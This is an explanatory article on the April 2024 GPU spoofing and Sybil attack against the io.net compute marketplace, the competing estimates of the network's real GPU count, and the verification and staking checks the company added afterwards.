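# The April 2024 GPU spoofing incident at io.net and the dispute over the network's size

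## What is io.net, and how were GPUs faked on it in April 2024?

io.net is an online marketplace for computing power. It rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most artificial intelligence models run, but the chips belong to other people: data centres, cryptocurrency miners and private owners who connect their machines over the internet. The company pays these suppliers partly in IO, its own crypto token. Businesses of this kind go by the name of decentralized physical infrastructure networks, or DePIN. In April 2024 io.net's public counter showed more than half a million GPUs, and first outside critics and then the company itself concluded that many of them were not real. Ahmad Shadid, the founder and chief executive, blamed people who had faked hardware in the hope of collecting tokens.

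### The business and its rewards

According to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN protocol io.net unveils rewards program ahead of April token launch* (2024), Shadid designed io.net to cut the computing costs of Dark Tick, a trading business he was building in 2020, and launched the network in November 2023. Its main product is the cluster, a group of GPUs that a customer can use as a single machine. In AlphaGrowth's *IO.net's Quest to Build the Largest Decentralized Cloud Network* (2024), recorded on 9 May, Garrison, an io.net executive also known as Hushky, said an A100 data-centre GPU cost roughly $1.50 to $1.60 an hour. An AI company might rent 64 or 128 of them at once.

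A supplier installs io.net's software and connects a machine, which the company calls a "worker". Suppliers are paid even while they wait for customers. Hushky compared this to ride-hailing, where he said drivers earn a base rate for being on the road and more when someone hires them.

Before the token existed, io.net rewarded suppliers with points for time spent waiting for work. On 28 February 2024 it announced Ignition, a rewards programme that would start on 1 March and also credit activity back to November. Shadid declined to tell The Block whether the points would become tokens, but he expected the token to launch on 28 April, the day the programme's first phase was to end. Suppliers could infer from the timing that the points might be converted.

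Under the rules in io.net's *Ignition Rewards Program*, suppliers earned points based on four things: hours of completed jobs, bandwidth, GPU model and hours online. An H100, which costs about $30,000, had a multiplier of 10, while most gaming cards under $1,000 had a multiplier of 0.25. One of those gaming cards passed off as an H100 would therefore score 40 times what it should on that factor. Because io.net would divide a fixed pool of rewards in proportion to points, every fake also reduced honest suppliers' share.

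In early March, IO Research, the developer of io.net, announced that it had raised $30 million in a round led by the venture firm Hack VC. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net hits $1 billion token valuation in latest funding round* attributed the $1 billion figure to two people with direct knowledge of the deal. This is a "fully diluted" valuation, meaning the price of one token multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist. Most investors bought in at a $500 million valuation, and only the last ones at $1 billion.

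io.net eventually set aside 17.5 million IO for suppliers in the first season, as its *Ignition Rewards Progam Overview* records. With a maximum supply of 800 million tokens, the $1 billion valuation would make that pool worth about $22 million.

### What a "GPU count" can mean

In the February announcement, io.net claimed access to "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", while Shadid spoke of more than 25,000 nodes. A week later, The Block reported the company's claim as more than 25,000 GPUs. The first two figures need not conflict, because one machine can hold several GPUs. But io.net's undated support page *Why is my worker Blocked?* gives a limit of eight GPUs per worker. Under that limit, 25,000 machines would hold 200,000 GPUs only if every one had eight.

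Much of the later dispute turned on the same looseness. At least five different quantities can pass for the size of such a network.

| Count | What it includes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | GPUs that the network lists as online, whether or not it has checked them | Whether the hardware exists |
| Verified | GPUs that have passed io.net's own test, called proof of work | Whether someone has fooled the test, and whether a customer could use the GPU |
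| Cluster-ready | Verified GPUs that io.net can group with others for a job | Whether the GPU is free now |
| Rentable | GPUs that a customer can order at a given moment and receive | Whether anyone wants them |
| Rented | GPUs that customers are paying for at that moment | How much more the network could supply |

In mid-2024 the research outlet Cryptonary read three of these counts off IO Explorer, io.net's public dashboard: 817,992 connected, 117,343 verified and 19,578 cluster-ready. The largest was about 42 times the smallest. By then the "connected" total covered every device that had connected in the previous 30 days, so a laptop that joined only once, for an afternoon, still counted. Such a total will always exceed the number of machines online at one time, even without any cheating.

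### From the first fakes to the post-mortem

io.net's staff knew about fake machines weeks before the story broke. IO Content Hub, a site that collected community notes on the team's question-and-answer sessions, has notes from 3 April that refer to a recent "fake worker" incident. The team told users that it was sending fast, heavy jobs to suspected fakes. A fake has no processor behind it, cannot finish the job and so gives itself away.

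Shadid later wrote that connections had grown exponentially after the March fundraising and the start of the incentives. The new devices looked normal at first, joining clusters and sending valid "heartbeats", the regular signals that show a device is online. According to a Cryptonews report on his statement, carried by CryptoRank, the growth then overwhelmed the company's infrastructure, and the team failed to see the underlying weaknesses.

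Users began to report people selling "virtualized GPUs" and other services for faking hardware. Shadid called this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. In a statement excerpted by Chainspot, he said the reports confirmed the team's suspicions and revealed the scale of the abuse.

Shadid wrote on 28 April that "ten days ago" the company had seen about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to connect, the largest number in the affair. That places the spike around 18 April. According to ABMedia's Chinese-language report *io.net回應攻擊事件*, io.net stressed on 18 April that it would exclude fake GPUs.

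The 1.8 million figure comes from Shadid and counts attempts to connect, not the number of fakes that got in or earned points. Some fakes may well have reached the public counter, since the critic Martin Shkreli said that io.net had at one point displayed 1.7 million GPUs. Shadid called what followed a "multi-day game of cat and mouse". Uzmancoin's *io.net CEO confirms network spoofing attack* quotes him describing a cycle in which the team removed fake devices and closed one route while the other side found new routes.

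The fakers had until 25 April, when io.net planned to take a snapshot recording which workers were live and therefore eligible for the first season's tokens. The team held another question session on the eve of the snapshot, and the community's notes from it differ on the schedule. IO Content Hub's *Last AMA Before TGE* (2024) reports that the token launch was postponed but the snapshot would stay on 25 April. A second set of notes reports that both were postponed, with the launch now likely around 6 May. io.net posted on 27 April that the snapshot had taken place on the 25th, as the first set of notes had indicated.

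According to the company, an alert went off at 1:05 am Pacific time on 25 April as someone was changing the records that described devices on the network. Hushky and Gaurav Sharma, the chief technical officer, both posted reports of the attack, and the company released a security update that forced machines to restart.

Shkreli and others publicly challenged io.net's numbers over the following weekend. Hushky, the company's chief strategy officer, conceded "We fucked up", but insisted that the network was still serving tens of thousands of compute hours a month, and hinted that Shkreli had personal motives. The Block reported these exchanges in *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, which carries a correction because it had called Hushky the chief security officer.

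Shadid published his post-mortem on 28 April, the token's original launch date. The token eventually launched on 11 June. He apologised, called much of the criticism reasonable and promised that a second rewards season would begin on 1 May. The post-mortem was titled "4/27 Incident Report", which is probably why some accounts date the attack to 27 April. But it covers more than that one incident, because Shadid wrote that the team had been expelling Sybil attackers for 120 hours, which goes back to 23 April, two days before the alert.

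### Faked hardware and altered records

In its statements, io.net described two problems, with different causes and possibly different people behind them. The press tends to report them as a single attack.

One was the faking of hardware by suppliers. io.net's support page defines GPU spoofing as pretending to use different hardware, or changing the hardware's identity, to obtain rewards unfairly. This includes presenting a modest card as an expensive one and reporting a GPU that doesn't exist. The Ignition rules show both the motive and the weakness, since suppliers earned points for time online, with or without a customer, and joining was free. In the AlphaGrowth recording two weeks later, Hushky argued that faking would not have happened if suppliers had already had to stake tokens (lock them up as a deposit), "because then there would be a cost" to enter. He was promoting the coming token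 at the time, and his claim that staking would have prevented all faking is too strong, because a deposit deters only those who expect to lose it. But his explanation, that suppliers could join for free and earn rewards while idle, fits what happened.

The other problem was that outsiders altered device records. Coinlive, relaying the Chinese outlet Foresight News, reported Shadid's explanation that the incident involved io.net's metadata API, which software uses to read and update each device's description. Outsiders could find out which user ID went with which device ID, and they used this to make unauthorized updates. io.net also blamed a shared access token, a credential that the system accepted without tying the request to a particular user. The system could therefore check that a request carried an acceptable credential, but not that it came from the device's owner.

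Shadid maintained that this affected only what visitors saw on the website. He said it gave nobody access to the GPUs and exposed no personal information, because io.net collects none. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* separates the two problems more clearly than most coverage, listing the sale of virtualized GPUs and the leak of user IDs as different techniques. Protos also says the leak was used to display fake nodes on the explorer, whereas Coinlive mentions only unauthorised updates to metadata. It is therefore unclear whether the intruders invented devices or rewrote the descriptions of existing ones.

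Their motive is also unknown. A supplier could earn tokens by faking an H100, but there is no obvious gain in tampering with the records of other people's machines. Whoever did it might have wanted to embarrass the company or spoil the snapshot. Shadid wrote only of "someone or some group".

Some accounts call the April attack an SQL injection. *Latest Developments on GPU Computing* (2024), by House of Chimera, a research firm that discloses a holding in IO tokens, also merges the two problems by saying that the injection inflated the number of GPUs. The label does not fit the flaw that io.net described. In an SQL injection, the attacker hides instructions in SQL, a database language, inside ordinary input such as a search term, and the program runs them by mistake. In the flaw io.net described, the system carried out a normal kind of update for the wrong person.

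That kind of flaw is usually called improper access control. GCVE's *CVE-2025-3653* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a close parallel in an internet-connected pet feeder. The maker's servers accepted any serial number without checking who owned the feeder, and the catalogue classes the flaw as improper access control. A leaked ID and an over-trusted token are not an injection, though an injection could still have played some part that io.net did not describe.

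### Why active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000

Within days of the alert, the number of active GPU connections dropped from about 600,000 to about 10,000. The removal of fake GPUs was only one of at least two causes, so the drop doesn't mean that 590,000 GPUs were fake and only 10,000 were real.

The other cause was the security update. House of Chimera explains that every GPU on the network had to authenticate itself, update its software and restart. ABMedia reports that machines that had not done so could no longer reach the uptime API, which registers a device as active, so they disappeared from the count whether real or fake. Data centre staff could fix this quickly, but someone who had left a gaming computer connected at home might not notice for days. Shadid warned that supply might be low for a while as partners rejoined.

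A third cause may have been that the snapshot had just taken place, so suppliers who had come only for the first season's tokens had less reason to stay. The team had expected this; in the notes from 24 April, a member called hanz says "Of course there will be a drop in GPU count" after the airdrop, and welcomes the slower growth that would follow. The effect was perhaps small, because a new season was about to begin on 1 May.

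No published figures show how much of the 590,000 each of these causes accounts for. Fakes probably account for most of it, given the 1.8 million attempts a week earlier and Shadid's final figure of about 12,000 real, usable GPUs. But the 10,000 was counted during the disruption. It left out an unknown number of genuine machines that were waiting for a restart, and it may have included fakes that had survived the update.

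The update coincided with the snapshot that decided who would receive tokens, which was unlucky for honest suppliers. io.net promised to review by hand the real workers that the snapshot had missed. For the following season, the rules in *Season 2* required workers to pass io.net's proof-of-work test and to be active at a snapshot on 31 May. From 25 June, according to *Block Rewards*, io.net paid suppliers IO every hour for making a GPU or CPU available, so they still had an incentive to appear to have a working machine.

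## How many of the GPUs were real?

On 27 April 2024, two days after the alert at io.net, former pharmaceutical executive Martin Shkreli asked on X how many GPUs the company had and gave four different figures. He saw one when he tried to deploy, got another by counting entries on IO Explorer by hand, and found two more that he could not account for. The highest figure in the post, which Chainspot reproduces, is 74 times the lowest. Shkreli also argued that the true figure was only 320. *The real number of GPUs in io.net is a mystery?* (rargulati and Shkreli, 2024), a compilation of posts by two critics, gives his reasoning.

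According to Protos, Shadid wrote in his post-mortem the next day that tests had identified 120,000 "verified" nodes, but that people had gamed this number too and about 12,000 real GPUs remained.

| Count | Who gave it, and when | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| 564,306 | Shkreli, 27 April | io.net's headline total |
| 120,000 | Shadid, 28 April | Nodes that had passed io.net's tests, including some that had fooled them |
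| 69,415 | Shkreli, 27 April | Unknown; Shkreli remarked only that it did not seem to change |
| About 12,000 | Shadid, 28 April | GPUs that io.net considered "clusterable, verifiably active and real" |
| 11,107 | Shkreli, 27 April | GPUs he counted by hand on IO Explorer |
| 7,648 | Shkreli, 27 April | The number he got when trying to deploy |
| 320 | Shkreli, by 1 May | GPUs that he said a customer could actually rent |

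The 69,415 may have been a count of machines. An undated Mirror blog post, *IO.NET – Empowering the Future of Decentralized AI Computing*, lists "more than 69,000 Worker Nodes" and over 40,000 GPUs on the network. It predates June 2024, since it calls the token "upcoming". If the 69,415 refers to those worker nodes, the headline total would require an average of 8.1 GPUs per machine, slightly more than the limit of eight on io.net's support page. But nobody has confirmed that the two figures count the same thing, and the limit may be newer than the count.

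### The company's figure of 12,000

Twelve thousand is about 2% of 564,306, but the other 98% were not necessarily fake, because the two figures measure different things. If the April headline figure covered the previous 30 days, as the "connected" total did by June, it also included real machines that had since left. The final figure counted only real GPUs that were active and suitable for a cluster, so it would exclude a real gaming card in someone's bedroom that could not join one.

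Shkreli's hand count is only 7% below io.net's figure of 12,000. This is the closest agreement in the dispute, and it came from opposing sides, but the two counts were not independent. Shkreli counted the GPUs displayed on io.net's own explorer, so he would have included any fake ones that had survived the security update and still appeared there. He also made his count when active connections had just fallen to about 10,000, so both counts may have described the same depleted list. The agreement is good evidence that io.net did not invent the 12,000 for its post-mortem, but weaker evidence that all 12,000 GPUs existed.

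The post-mortem figure was probably too low, since many suppliers had not yet restarted their machines after the security update. By 10 June, IO Explorer showed 19,578 cluster-ready GPUs, 63% more. Some of the additional GPUs were probably in machines that had been offline in April, though others may have joined for the second rewards season.

The figure could also have been too high, since only io.net had checked the devices. Its tests had just passed 120,000 nodes, ten times the number it ended up accepting, so it might still have been missing some fakes. Protos reports the result but not how io.net separated real devices from fake ones.

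### Shkreli's case for 320

Shkreli argued for the lowest figure. The explorer listed the GPUs as "free", but he found that he could not rent them. He reasoned that suppliers want to be paid, so a real, idle GPU should be available to rent. He said that only 320 could be rented and that the others therefore "don't truly exist".

This is wrong as a claim about hardware. A GPU can be switched on and idle but unavailable because its software is out of date, its connection is too slow or the ordering system has failed. Shkreli was also trying to rent during a week when io.net was forcing machines to restart. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) later tried to rent from Akash, a rival DePIN marketplace, for *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, a hands-on comparison of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They could not get an H100 or H200, and gave up on a consumer RTX 4090 after a few hours without a bid.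 By Shkreli's reasoning, Akash had no GPUs, but House of Chimera had put it at about 425 in May 2024, with roughly a quarter of them in use.

But the rule is a fair test of usable supply, because customers can't use GPUs they can't rent. A rental is also much harder to fake than a signal that a device is online, because the GPU has to do the work. Nor does high demand explain why these GPUs couldn't be rented, since io.net's explorer showed them as free.

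Nobody can repeat Shkreli's count of 320, because he did not explain in his published argument which models he tried to order, in which locations, or how many at once. Any of these could change the result. The figure is best read as one customer's experience during a bad week.

House of Chimera ran reliability and stress tests on several sets of io.net clusters in April 2024 and reported that, apart from a few problems, they performed as expected. In one case it received RTX 3060 Ti cards instead of the more powerful 3080s it had ordered. These were real GPUs with the wrong label, so counting real and fake devices would not have revealed the fault. House of Chimera says the team has since dealt with the mislabelling. The tests show that io.net could deliver working clusters, but not how many GPUs it had, and the report does not give the size of the clusters. The firm also holds IO tokens,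 which gives it a financial interest in the network.

The other critic in the compilation, rargulati, doubted that the hardware would be useful even if it were all real, because the owner of a home computer may start a game and interrupt a customer's job. This helps explain why a large pool of consumer cards can shrink so much once a customer needs a dependable cluster, though it has no bearing on how many GPUs existed.

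### io.net's replies

Besides admitting a mistake, Hushky had pointed to the tens of thousands of compute hours that the network was serving each month. A GPU running nonstop for a month provides about 720 hours. If a compute hour means one GPU working for one hour, even 99,000 of them would take fewer than 140 GPUs. Hushky's figure shows that io.net had real, working hardware and paying or at least active users, but it would fit a network of 320 GPUs, 12,000 or half a million equally well.

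io.net also gave a live demonstration of a cluster on 28 April. A demonstration of this kind can prove that the GPUs in the cluster exist and work together, which answers anyone who thought the whole network was a fiction. It says nothing about machines outside the cluster, so it can only set a minimum.

Hushky suggested that Shkreli had a rival product, in reply to a post claiming that he might soon launch one, and described io.net as "collateral damage in a personal situation". Neither Shkreli nor io.net immediately answered The Block's request for comment. The suggestion has no bearing on the GPU count. A rival product would be a reason to check Shkreli's numbers carefully, but at least the hand count came from pages that any visitor could open, and the company's own total was close to it.

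io.net's most useful response was to change its dashboard. CryptoRank reports that the company began to show connected devices separately from those that had passed its proof-of-work test. Together with the cluster-ready count, these figures let readers see that not all connected devices were available to customers.

### Shadid's resignation

Shadid resigned as chief executive on 9 June 2024, two days before the token launch. Blockhead's *Io.net CEO Ahmad Shadid Exits "Immediately" Two Days Before Token Launch* quotes him as saying he was leaving so that io.net could "move forward without distraction". He acknowledged "allegations regarding my past" without saying what they were. Tory Green, a co-founder and the chief operating officer, replaced him.

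Greg Osuri, co-founder and chief executive of Akash, a direct competitor, said he was glad to see io.net "taking steps in the right direction". His remark is not evidence of why Shadid left.

Many people connected Shadid's departure with the GPU dispute. Cryptonary's *AI + DePIN* (2024) reports speculation that the "allegations" he mentioned were about the GPU numbers, although "my past" is an odd way to describe events six weeks old. The company said that the change followed "multiple months of transition planning". If true, the planning began close to the April dispute or before it, but the abrupt announcement seems inconsistent with that account. Some people also suspected that Shadid wanted to sell his tokens at the launch. He replied that a lock-up and vesting schedule bound him for four years. None of this establishes that the GPU dispute caused his resignation.

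### The counts after April 2024

Large GPU counts had also circulated before the incident. The figure in Tom's Hardware's *107,000 Repurposed Crytpomining GPUs Up for Rent for AI workloads* referred to GPUs on a waiting list, according to the article. In March 2024, Cryptonary recommended io.net to its readers partly because the network listed 30,885 GPUs. In June, Cryptonary found only 19,578 cluster-ready GPUs and inferred that the team had originally reported the wrong number. That may be right, but Cryptonary was comparing a total from before the dashboard changed with the strictest of the three counts that came after.

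The gap between the broad and narrow counts is clearer in later figures. The early 2025 figures come from a 2026 review of io.net by Own Your Mind, an independent newsletter.

| Date | Broadest count | Verified | Available or cluster-ready | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nearly 800,000 connected in 30 days | 40,000 | Over 10,000 "constantly available" | House of Chimera |
| 10 June 2024 | 817,992 connected in 30 days | 117,343 | 19,578 cluster-ready | Cryptonary |
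| First quarter of 2025 | 327,000 registered | 6,720 active on an average day | 5,350 cluster-ready | Own Your Mind |

The verified count almost tripled between May and June 2024, bringing it close to the 120,000 that io.net had just rejected as gamed. The second season's rules gave honest owners a reason to get verified, but also gave dishonest owners a reason to try to cheat the test again. The cluster-ready count, which was one sixth of the verified total, is the more cautious estimate for June.

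By early 2025, the network looked smaller. The newsletter Own Your Mind attributes a figure of 327,000 GPUs to io.net and calls them "registered" in most places but "verified" in one. Only 6,720 GPUs were both verified and active on an average day, about 2% of those registered. The newsletter calls this share "utilisation", although it counts active GPUs whether or not anyone was renting them. It also reports that the verified count had fallen by 11.1% from the previous quarter.

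No original io.net publication containing the three figures for 2025 has been found, so they rely on a secondary source. If they are accurate and io.net was still using "cluster-ready" in the same sense, the supply of such GPUs had fallen by almost three quarters since June 2024. A blog post by brennanhm in *DePIN Spotlight* cites the explorer for a total of "over 5,000 GPUs/CPUs". This total is similar, but it includes CPUs, and the post is undated, so it can't be placed in the sequence.

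The big numbers survived anyway. Rabbit, in *What Is io.net?*, a guide for 2026, still credits the network with more than 100,000 idle GPUs.

### Independent counts and rental tests

Later in 2024, under Green, io.net promised that independent validators would soon check its GPU count and sales figures. There is no sign that it published a count checked this way. In November 2024, Invezz's *io.net partners with NovaNet to launch zero-knowledge proofs for GPU ID verification* (2024) reported that NovaNet would supply a tool for confirming that an individual GPU is what its supplier claims. The tool could make a count more trustworthy, but NovaNet did not announce a count. Nearly two years later, Solana Compass's profile of io.net (2026) noted that most of the company's growth figures came from io.net itself, and that no outside auditor had checked the compute hours or token volumes it listed.

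In November 2025, Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis rated 84 GPU clouds for ClusterMAX, after renting from those they could. There seems to be no ClusterMAX review of io.net. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists 67 companies in its Bronze, Underperforming and Unavailable tiers, including io.net's rivals Akash, Aethir, Salad and Clore, but not io.net. The higher tiers include much larger clouds such as CoreWeave, Oracle and Google. The index does include GPU.net, which is a different company.

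The test of GPU.net shows what a review of io.net might have found. GPU.net's homepage advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. The testers got booking errors when they tried to rent the most powerful versions of the H100 and H200, but they eventually rented a less powerful H100 and a machine with two L40S cards. They traced the H100 to a Hyperstack data centre in Montreal and the L40S machine to a Sharon AI data centre in Melbourne. SemiAnalysis reviewed both companies as separate clouds. A marketplace can therefore advertise the same GPUs as their owner, and adding up the totals would count some GPUs twice. Io.net's total could include GPUs that are also counted elsewhere, because it has drawn part of its supply from other networks, including Render.

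House of Chimera's cluster tests from April 2024 thus remain the nearest thing to an outside rental test of io.net.

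## What checks did io.net add, and what do they prove?

With so little outside testing, the evidence for the network's later GPU counts comes mostly from io.net's own checks. The company hurriedly added the first of these in late April 2024. It replaced the shared access token with logins tied to individual users, began checking input to its programs, and kept better logs. The user logins addressed the flaw that had allowed device records to be altered. Input checks are the usual defence against SQL injection, which may be why the incident was labelled an SQL injection attack.

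None of these repairs would stop suppliers from using their own accounts to connect fake GPUs. To prevent that, io.net relied on proof of work, a puzzle that takes real computation to solve but very little to check. The company said that rolling out this test had provoked the fakers to escalate. That is plausible, because the test threatened their rewards, but the explanation also presents a security failure as a result of the company's vigilance. The early test was a weak filter, as the gamed count of 120,000 showed.

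Attempts to cheat continued after the token launch. According to *Block Rewards*, io.net stopped paying rewards for Ryzen Threadrippers, a line of powerful AMD processors, on 5 July, evidently in 2024. It had received reports of "malicious actors" trying to slip them into the rewards system, which had been running for ten days. The ban also applied to honest Threadripper owners, which suggests io.net could not yet reliably tell their machines from the fakes.

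### The 2024 programme and what came of it

That summer the new chief executive, Tory Green, announced a longer programme, most of it due within a quarter. io.net would add a memory check and stricter processor benchmarks to proof of work, and verify the identity of enterprise suppliers. Suppliers would have to deposit ("stake") IO tokens, and those who cheated would lose some of their deposit ("slashing"). The company also promised to publish test data every hour, reward anyone who spotted fraud in it, and bring in outside validators.

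The first check was a deposit of at least 200 IO per processor. *DePin Project Io.net's Staking Program Attracts $1.5 Million* (Notariya, 2024) reported on 26 August that suppliers had deposited about 654,940 IO within a week of the launch. That would cover at most 3,274 processors, far fewer than the 19,578 cluster-ready GPUs on IO Explorer in June, though many suppliers may have joined later. The deposit total came from Solscan, a public viewer for the Solana blockchain, so it did not depend on io.net's dashboard. Deposits can't prove that a GPU exists, but they limit how many processors qualify for rewards.

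The deposit requirement also makes it harder to compare cluster-ready counts over time. According to io.net's *How to Stake Your Worker*, a worker needs a deposit to become cluster-ready. That rule did not exist in June 2024, so some of the apparent fall to 5,350 in early 2025 may come from owners of real GPUs who did not want to buy IO.

io.net's rules allow slashing, but no dated case of it is publicly known. Under *IO Staking*, a supplier who fakes hardware or compromises data can lose part of the deposit, as well as rewards already earned. If the supplier opens a ticket, io.net's support staff must present technical evidence, and the supplier has a month to appeal before io.net destroys the tokens. A 2025 version, *$IO Staking*, covered only malicious behaviour, and io.net later extended the penalty to inadequate service. io.net can also block a worker, which cuts off a cheating supplier's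 future income but doesn't touch the deposit.

It is unclear whether enterprise suppliers ever went through the promised identity checks. According to *Device Onboarding*, suppliers in general can register with a Google, Apple, X or Worldcoin account. Worldcoin scans irises to establish that each account belongs to a different person, but anyone can open several Google accounts, so registration by itself does little to prevent a Sybil attack.

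io.net did release the data. In May 2026, *Monitor Block Rewards* offered a spreadsheet for each hourly "block" of rewards, and the dashboard listed the workers that had passed and failed. An outsider could use these to check io.net's totals or look for suspicious patterns. They could not use them to test the hardware, however, because a fake that had fooled io.net would appear as a pass. The instructions for the downloads make no mention of the reward that Green had promised for finding fraud.

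For outside validation, io.net partnered with FLock, which runs a decentralised platform for training AI. Cointelegraph's *Io.net partners to launch world-first proof-of-AI* (2024), based on a press release, described a system for telling suppliers who contribute computing power from those who only simulate it. Okwatch's *io.net Partners with FLock.io to Develop First Proof of AI* reported that the system would give nodes AI training tasks. FLock would use synthetic data and compare each node's performance with what a GPU of the claimed speed and memory should achieve.

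Testing GPUs with AI training tasks would come closer to what customers pay for than a puzzle does. The results would also be harder to check, because they can vary between honest runs, whereas anyone can verify a puzzle's answer at once. io.net does not mention AI tasks in its description of its hourly test, and the announcement is not evidence that FLock has validated any of the network's GPUs.

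### The hourly test

io.net describes the test in *What is Proof-of-Work?* and compares it to the method behind Bitcoin. A device receives a puzzle and must find a number, called a nonce, that produces a result with a certain pattern, such as a set number of zeros at the beginning. In Bitcoin, the computer combines each candidate number with other data and puts them through a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of digits. There is no known shortcut, so the machine has to keep guessing.

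If the result must begin with *k* zeros in binary, a machine needs 2^*k* guesses on average. Thirty zeros take about a billion guesses, and each additional zero doubles that number. Checking an answer takes only one calculation. A slow card can still solve the puzzle, but it will take too long to pass as a fast one.

The device must also have the amount of memory its supplier reported. io.net added this step because two cards can solve puzzles at similar speeds and still differ in memory. Nvidia's A100, for example, comes with either 40 or 80 gigabytes, and a customer whose AI model needs 60 can't run it on the smaller card alone. The memory check could also expose the kind of substitution House of Chimera found, since an RTX 3060 Ti has less memory than a 3080.

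The device then submits its answer. If the answer fits the pattern, io.net records a pass and shows a blue icon under the device's name. A device waiting for its first result has a grey mark, and one that fails has a red label. The process can keep a machine busy for up to 15 minutes an hour, or six hours a day.

A correctly configured device can fail the test because the search for a nonce depends on luck. io.net acknowledges a "slight chance" that such a device will run out of time. That chance depends on the time limit. For a single puzzle, about 5% of attempts by correctly configured devices would fail if the limit were three times the average solving time, and below 1% would fail if it were five times the average. io.net gives neither the limit nor the number of zeros it requires.

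Other failures have ordinary causes, such as old drivers or another program using the GPU's memory. On Windows, machines with more than three GPUs have a "high probability" of failing, so io.net recommends Linux for them. A count of verified GPUs can therefore leave out real hardware as well as include fakes.

### Proof of time-lock and the exemptions

A supplier could pass a single test with a borrowed machine, so io.net also checks that devices stay online. It calls this check proof of time-lock, though it is closer to an uptime record than a mathematical proof. To qualify for an hourly reward, a device needs five hours of good uptime, a sufficient deposit and an acceptable connection, among other things. io.net tests the device's uptime and proof of work again at the end of the hour.

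Rented devices skip the puzzle because it would compete with the customer's job for the same processor, but they still have to stay online. The exemption makes sense if the customer is independent of the supplier, since someone paying for a GPU will soon notice if it doesn't work. However, the customer may not notice if it is a slightly weaker model than the one they ordered.

Head nodes, the machines that coordinate the others in a cluster, are exempt too. io.net says this is because they must always be available for jobs. This is a bigger gap than the exemption for rented devices, because a head node can collect a reward for uptime alone, even if neither a puzzle nor a customer tests its hardware during that hour. By November 2026, io.net had removed both exemptions from *Monitor Block Rewards*, but it did not say there whether it had also dropped them in practice.

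### What a pass establishes

A pass is fairly good evidence that hardware with the claimed memory and roughly the claimed power responded during that hour. A long run of passes is better evidence, because a cheater would have to keep comparable hardware running hour after hour, which reduces the advantage of faking a GPU over supplying a real one.

But the answer to a puzzle doesn't identify the chip that found it or the chip's owner, so someone who has leased a GPU from another cloud can pass as easily as its owner. The answer doesn't show where the chip is, either. *Why is my worker Blocked?* warns suppliers against using a VPN, which disguises a computer's location, to get around io.net's regional restrictions.

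Solving the puzzle also proves little about a device's connection, because the puzzle and its answer are tiny compared with the data in an AI job. io.net measures connections separately and sorts devices into tiers. It recommends that suppliers who want a better chance of getting customers have download speeds above 500 megabits per second, five times the minimum for token rewards.

A pass also doesn't mean that a customer can rent the GPU. A newly connected device needs a deposit and can't be rented for the first 12 hours. A supplier might also use the GPU for something else between tests. io.net addressed this in *Device Utilization Threshold*, which from 4 November 2024 required devices offered for rent to stay almost idle, with a limit of 5% of GPU capacity for an H100 and 20% for many gaming cards. Suppliers who exceed the limit risk being blocked and losing block rewards. The rule makes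 it more likely that a verified GPU is free, but only renting it would confirm that.

io.net offers a much stronger check for its "confidential" virtual machines, which use Nvidia H200s. *Overview*, a collection of io.net's guides, explains how customers can verify these machines with Nvidia's own software. Nvidia builds a unique identity and secret keys into each GPU. The GPU signs a fresh random challenge, and the customer's software traces the signature back to Nvidia and checks the firmware for tampering. This takes about 30 seconds.

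Attestation is a process that establishes which chip a device contains, whereas proof of work tests what the device can do. A network that recorded these identities could avoid counting the same chip twice. However, attestation works only on GPUs that support confidential computing, which rules out most of the gaming cards on io.net. It also does not show whether the data centre and the host computer's software are secure.

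### How much a rental adds to a supplier's score

Proof of work decides whether a device qualifies for a reward, and a formula then decides how large the reward is. io.net published the formula in several guides, including *Workers*, but every copy begins with a plus sign, so at least one opening term is missing. The rest of it reads:

score = ((… + 0.02 × connectivity tier ÷ 4 + 2 × hardware multiplier × number of processors) × 100 + 0.05 × rented) × 10

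"Rented" is 1 if a customer hired the device and 0 if not. An H100 has an earning multiplier of 10 in *IO Staking*. If that is also its hardware multiplier, an H100 contributes 2 × 10 × 1 × 100 × 10 = 20,000 points. A rental contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, one forty-thousandth as much. Moving up one connectivity tier adds 5 points, ten times as much as a rental.

The missing term would change the total score, but it probably wouldn't change this comparison, because the formula already has a separate term for rentals. A gaming card with a multiplier of 0.25 gets 500 points for the hardware and still only half a point for the rental.

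io.net divides each hour's GPU rewards in proportion to these scores. In its own example, a device with 8,150 points on a network with 115 million would receive about 0.007% of them. Half a point more or less would make no visible difference.

The formula did almost nothing to reward useful hardware over hardware that merely passed the tests, although suppliers also had a reason to want customers, who pay for the GPUs they rent. Someone who passed off a gaming card as an H100 could gain 19,500 points, while an honest supplier gained half a point for a rental. *Workers* mentioned a possible "significant increase" in the weight for rentals, to encourage "practical and usable" GPUs. io.net later changed how it pays suppliers, and by November 2026 the formula was gone from *Monitor Block Rewards*.

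### What a deposit costs

The deposit is meant to make this kind of cheating expensive. For each processor, a supplier must deposit 200 IO times the earning multiplier, with a minimum of 200 IO. An H100 requires 2,000 IO, so a server with eight of them requires 16,000 IO. io.net was still using the H100 example in *Proposed Device Block Reward Multiplier* in June 2025, when it warned that requirements might rise for some devices from 1 July.

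Because io.net sets the deposit in tokens, its dollar value depends on the market. Notariya put the 654,940 IO deposited in August 2024 at about $1.5 million, which implies a price of $2.29. AlexaBlockchain reported $0.1675 on 11 June 2026, and by September the price was about $0.14. Assuming that the number of tokens has not changed, the deposits were worth:

| Date | Price of 1 IO | Gaming card with a multiplier of 0.25 | One H100 | Eight H100s |
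|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $2.29 | $458 | $4,580 | $36,640 |
| June 2026 | $0.1675 | $33.50 | $335 | $2,680 |
| September 2026 | About $0.14 | $28 | $280 | $2,240 |

The deposit for an H100 fell by about 94%, from around 15% of the price of a $30,000 card to less than 1%. The supplier may not have to provide all of it, because *3rd Party Staking* lets other people contribute once the owner has put up a minimum share, usually half.

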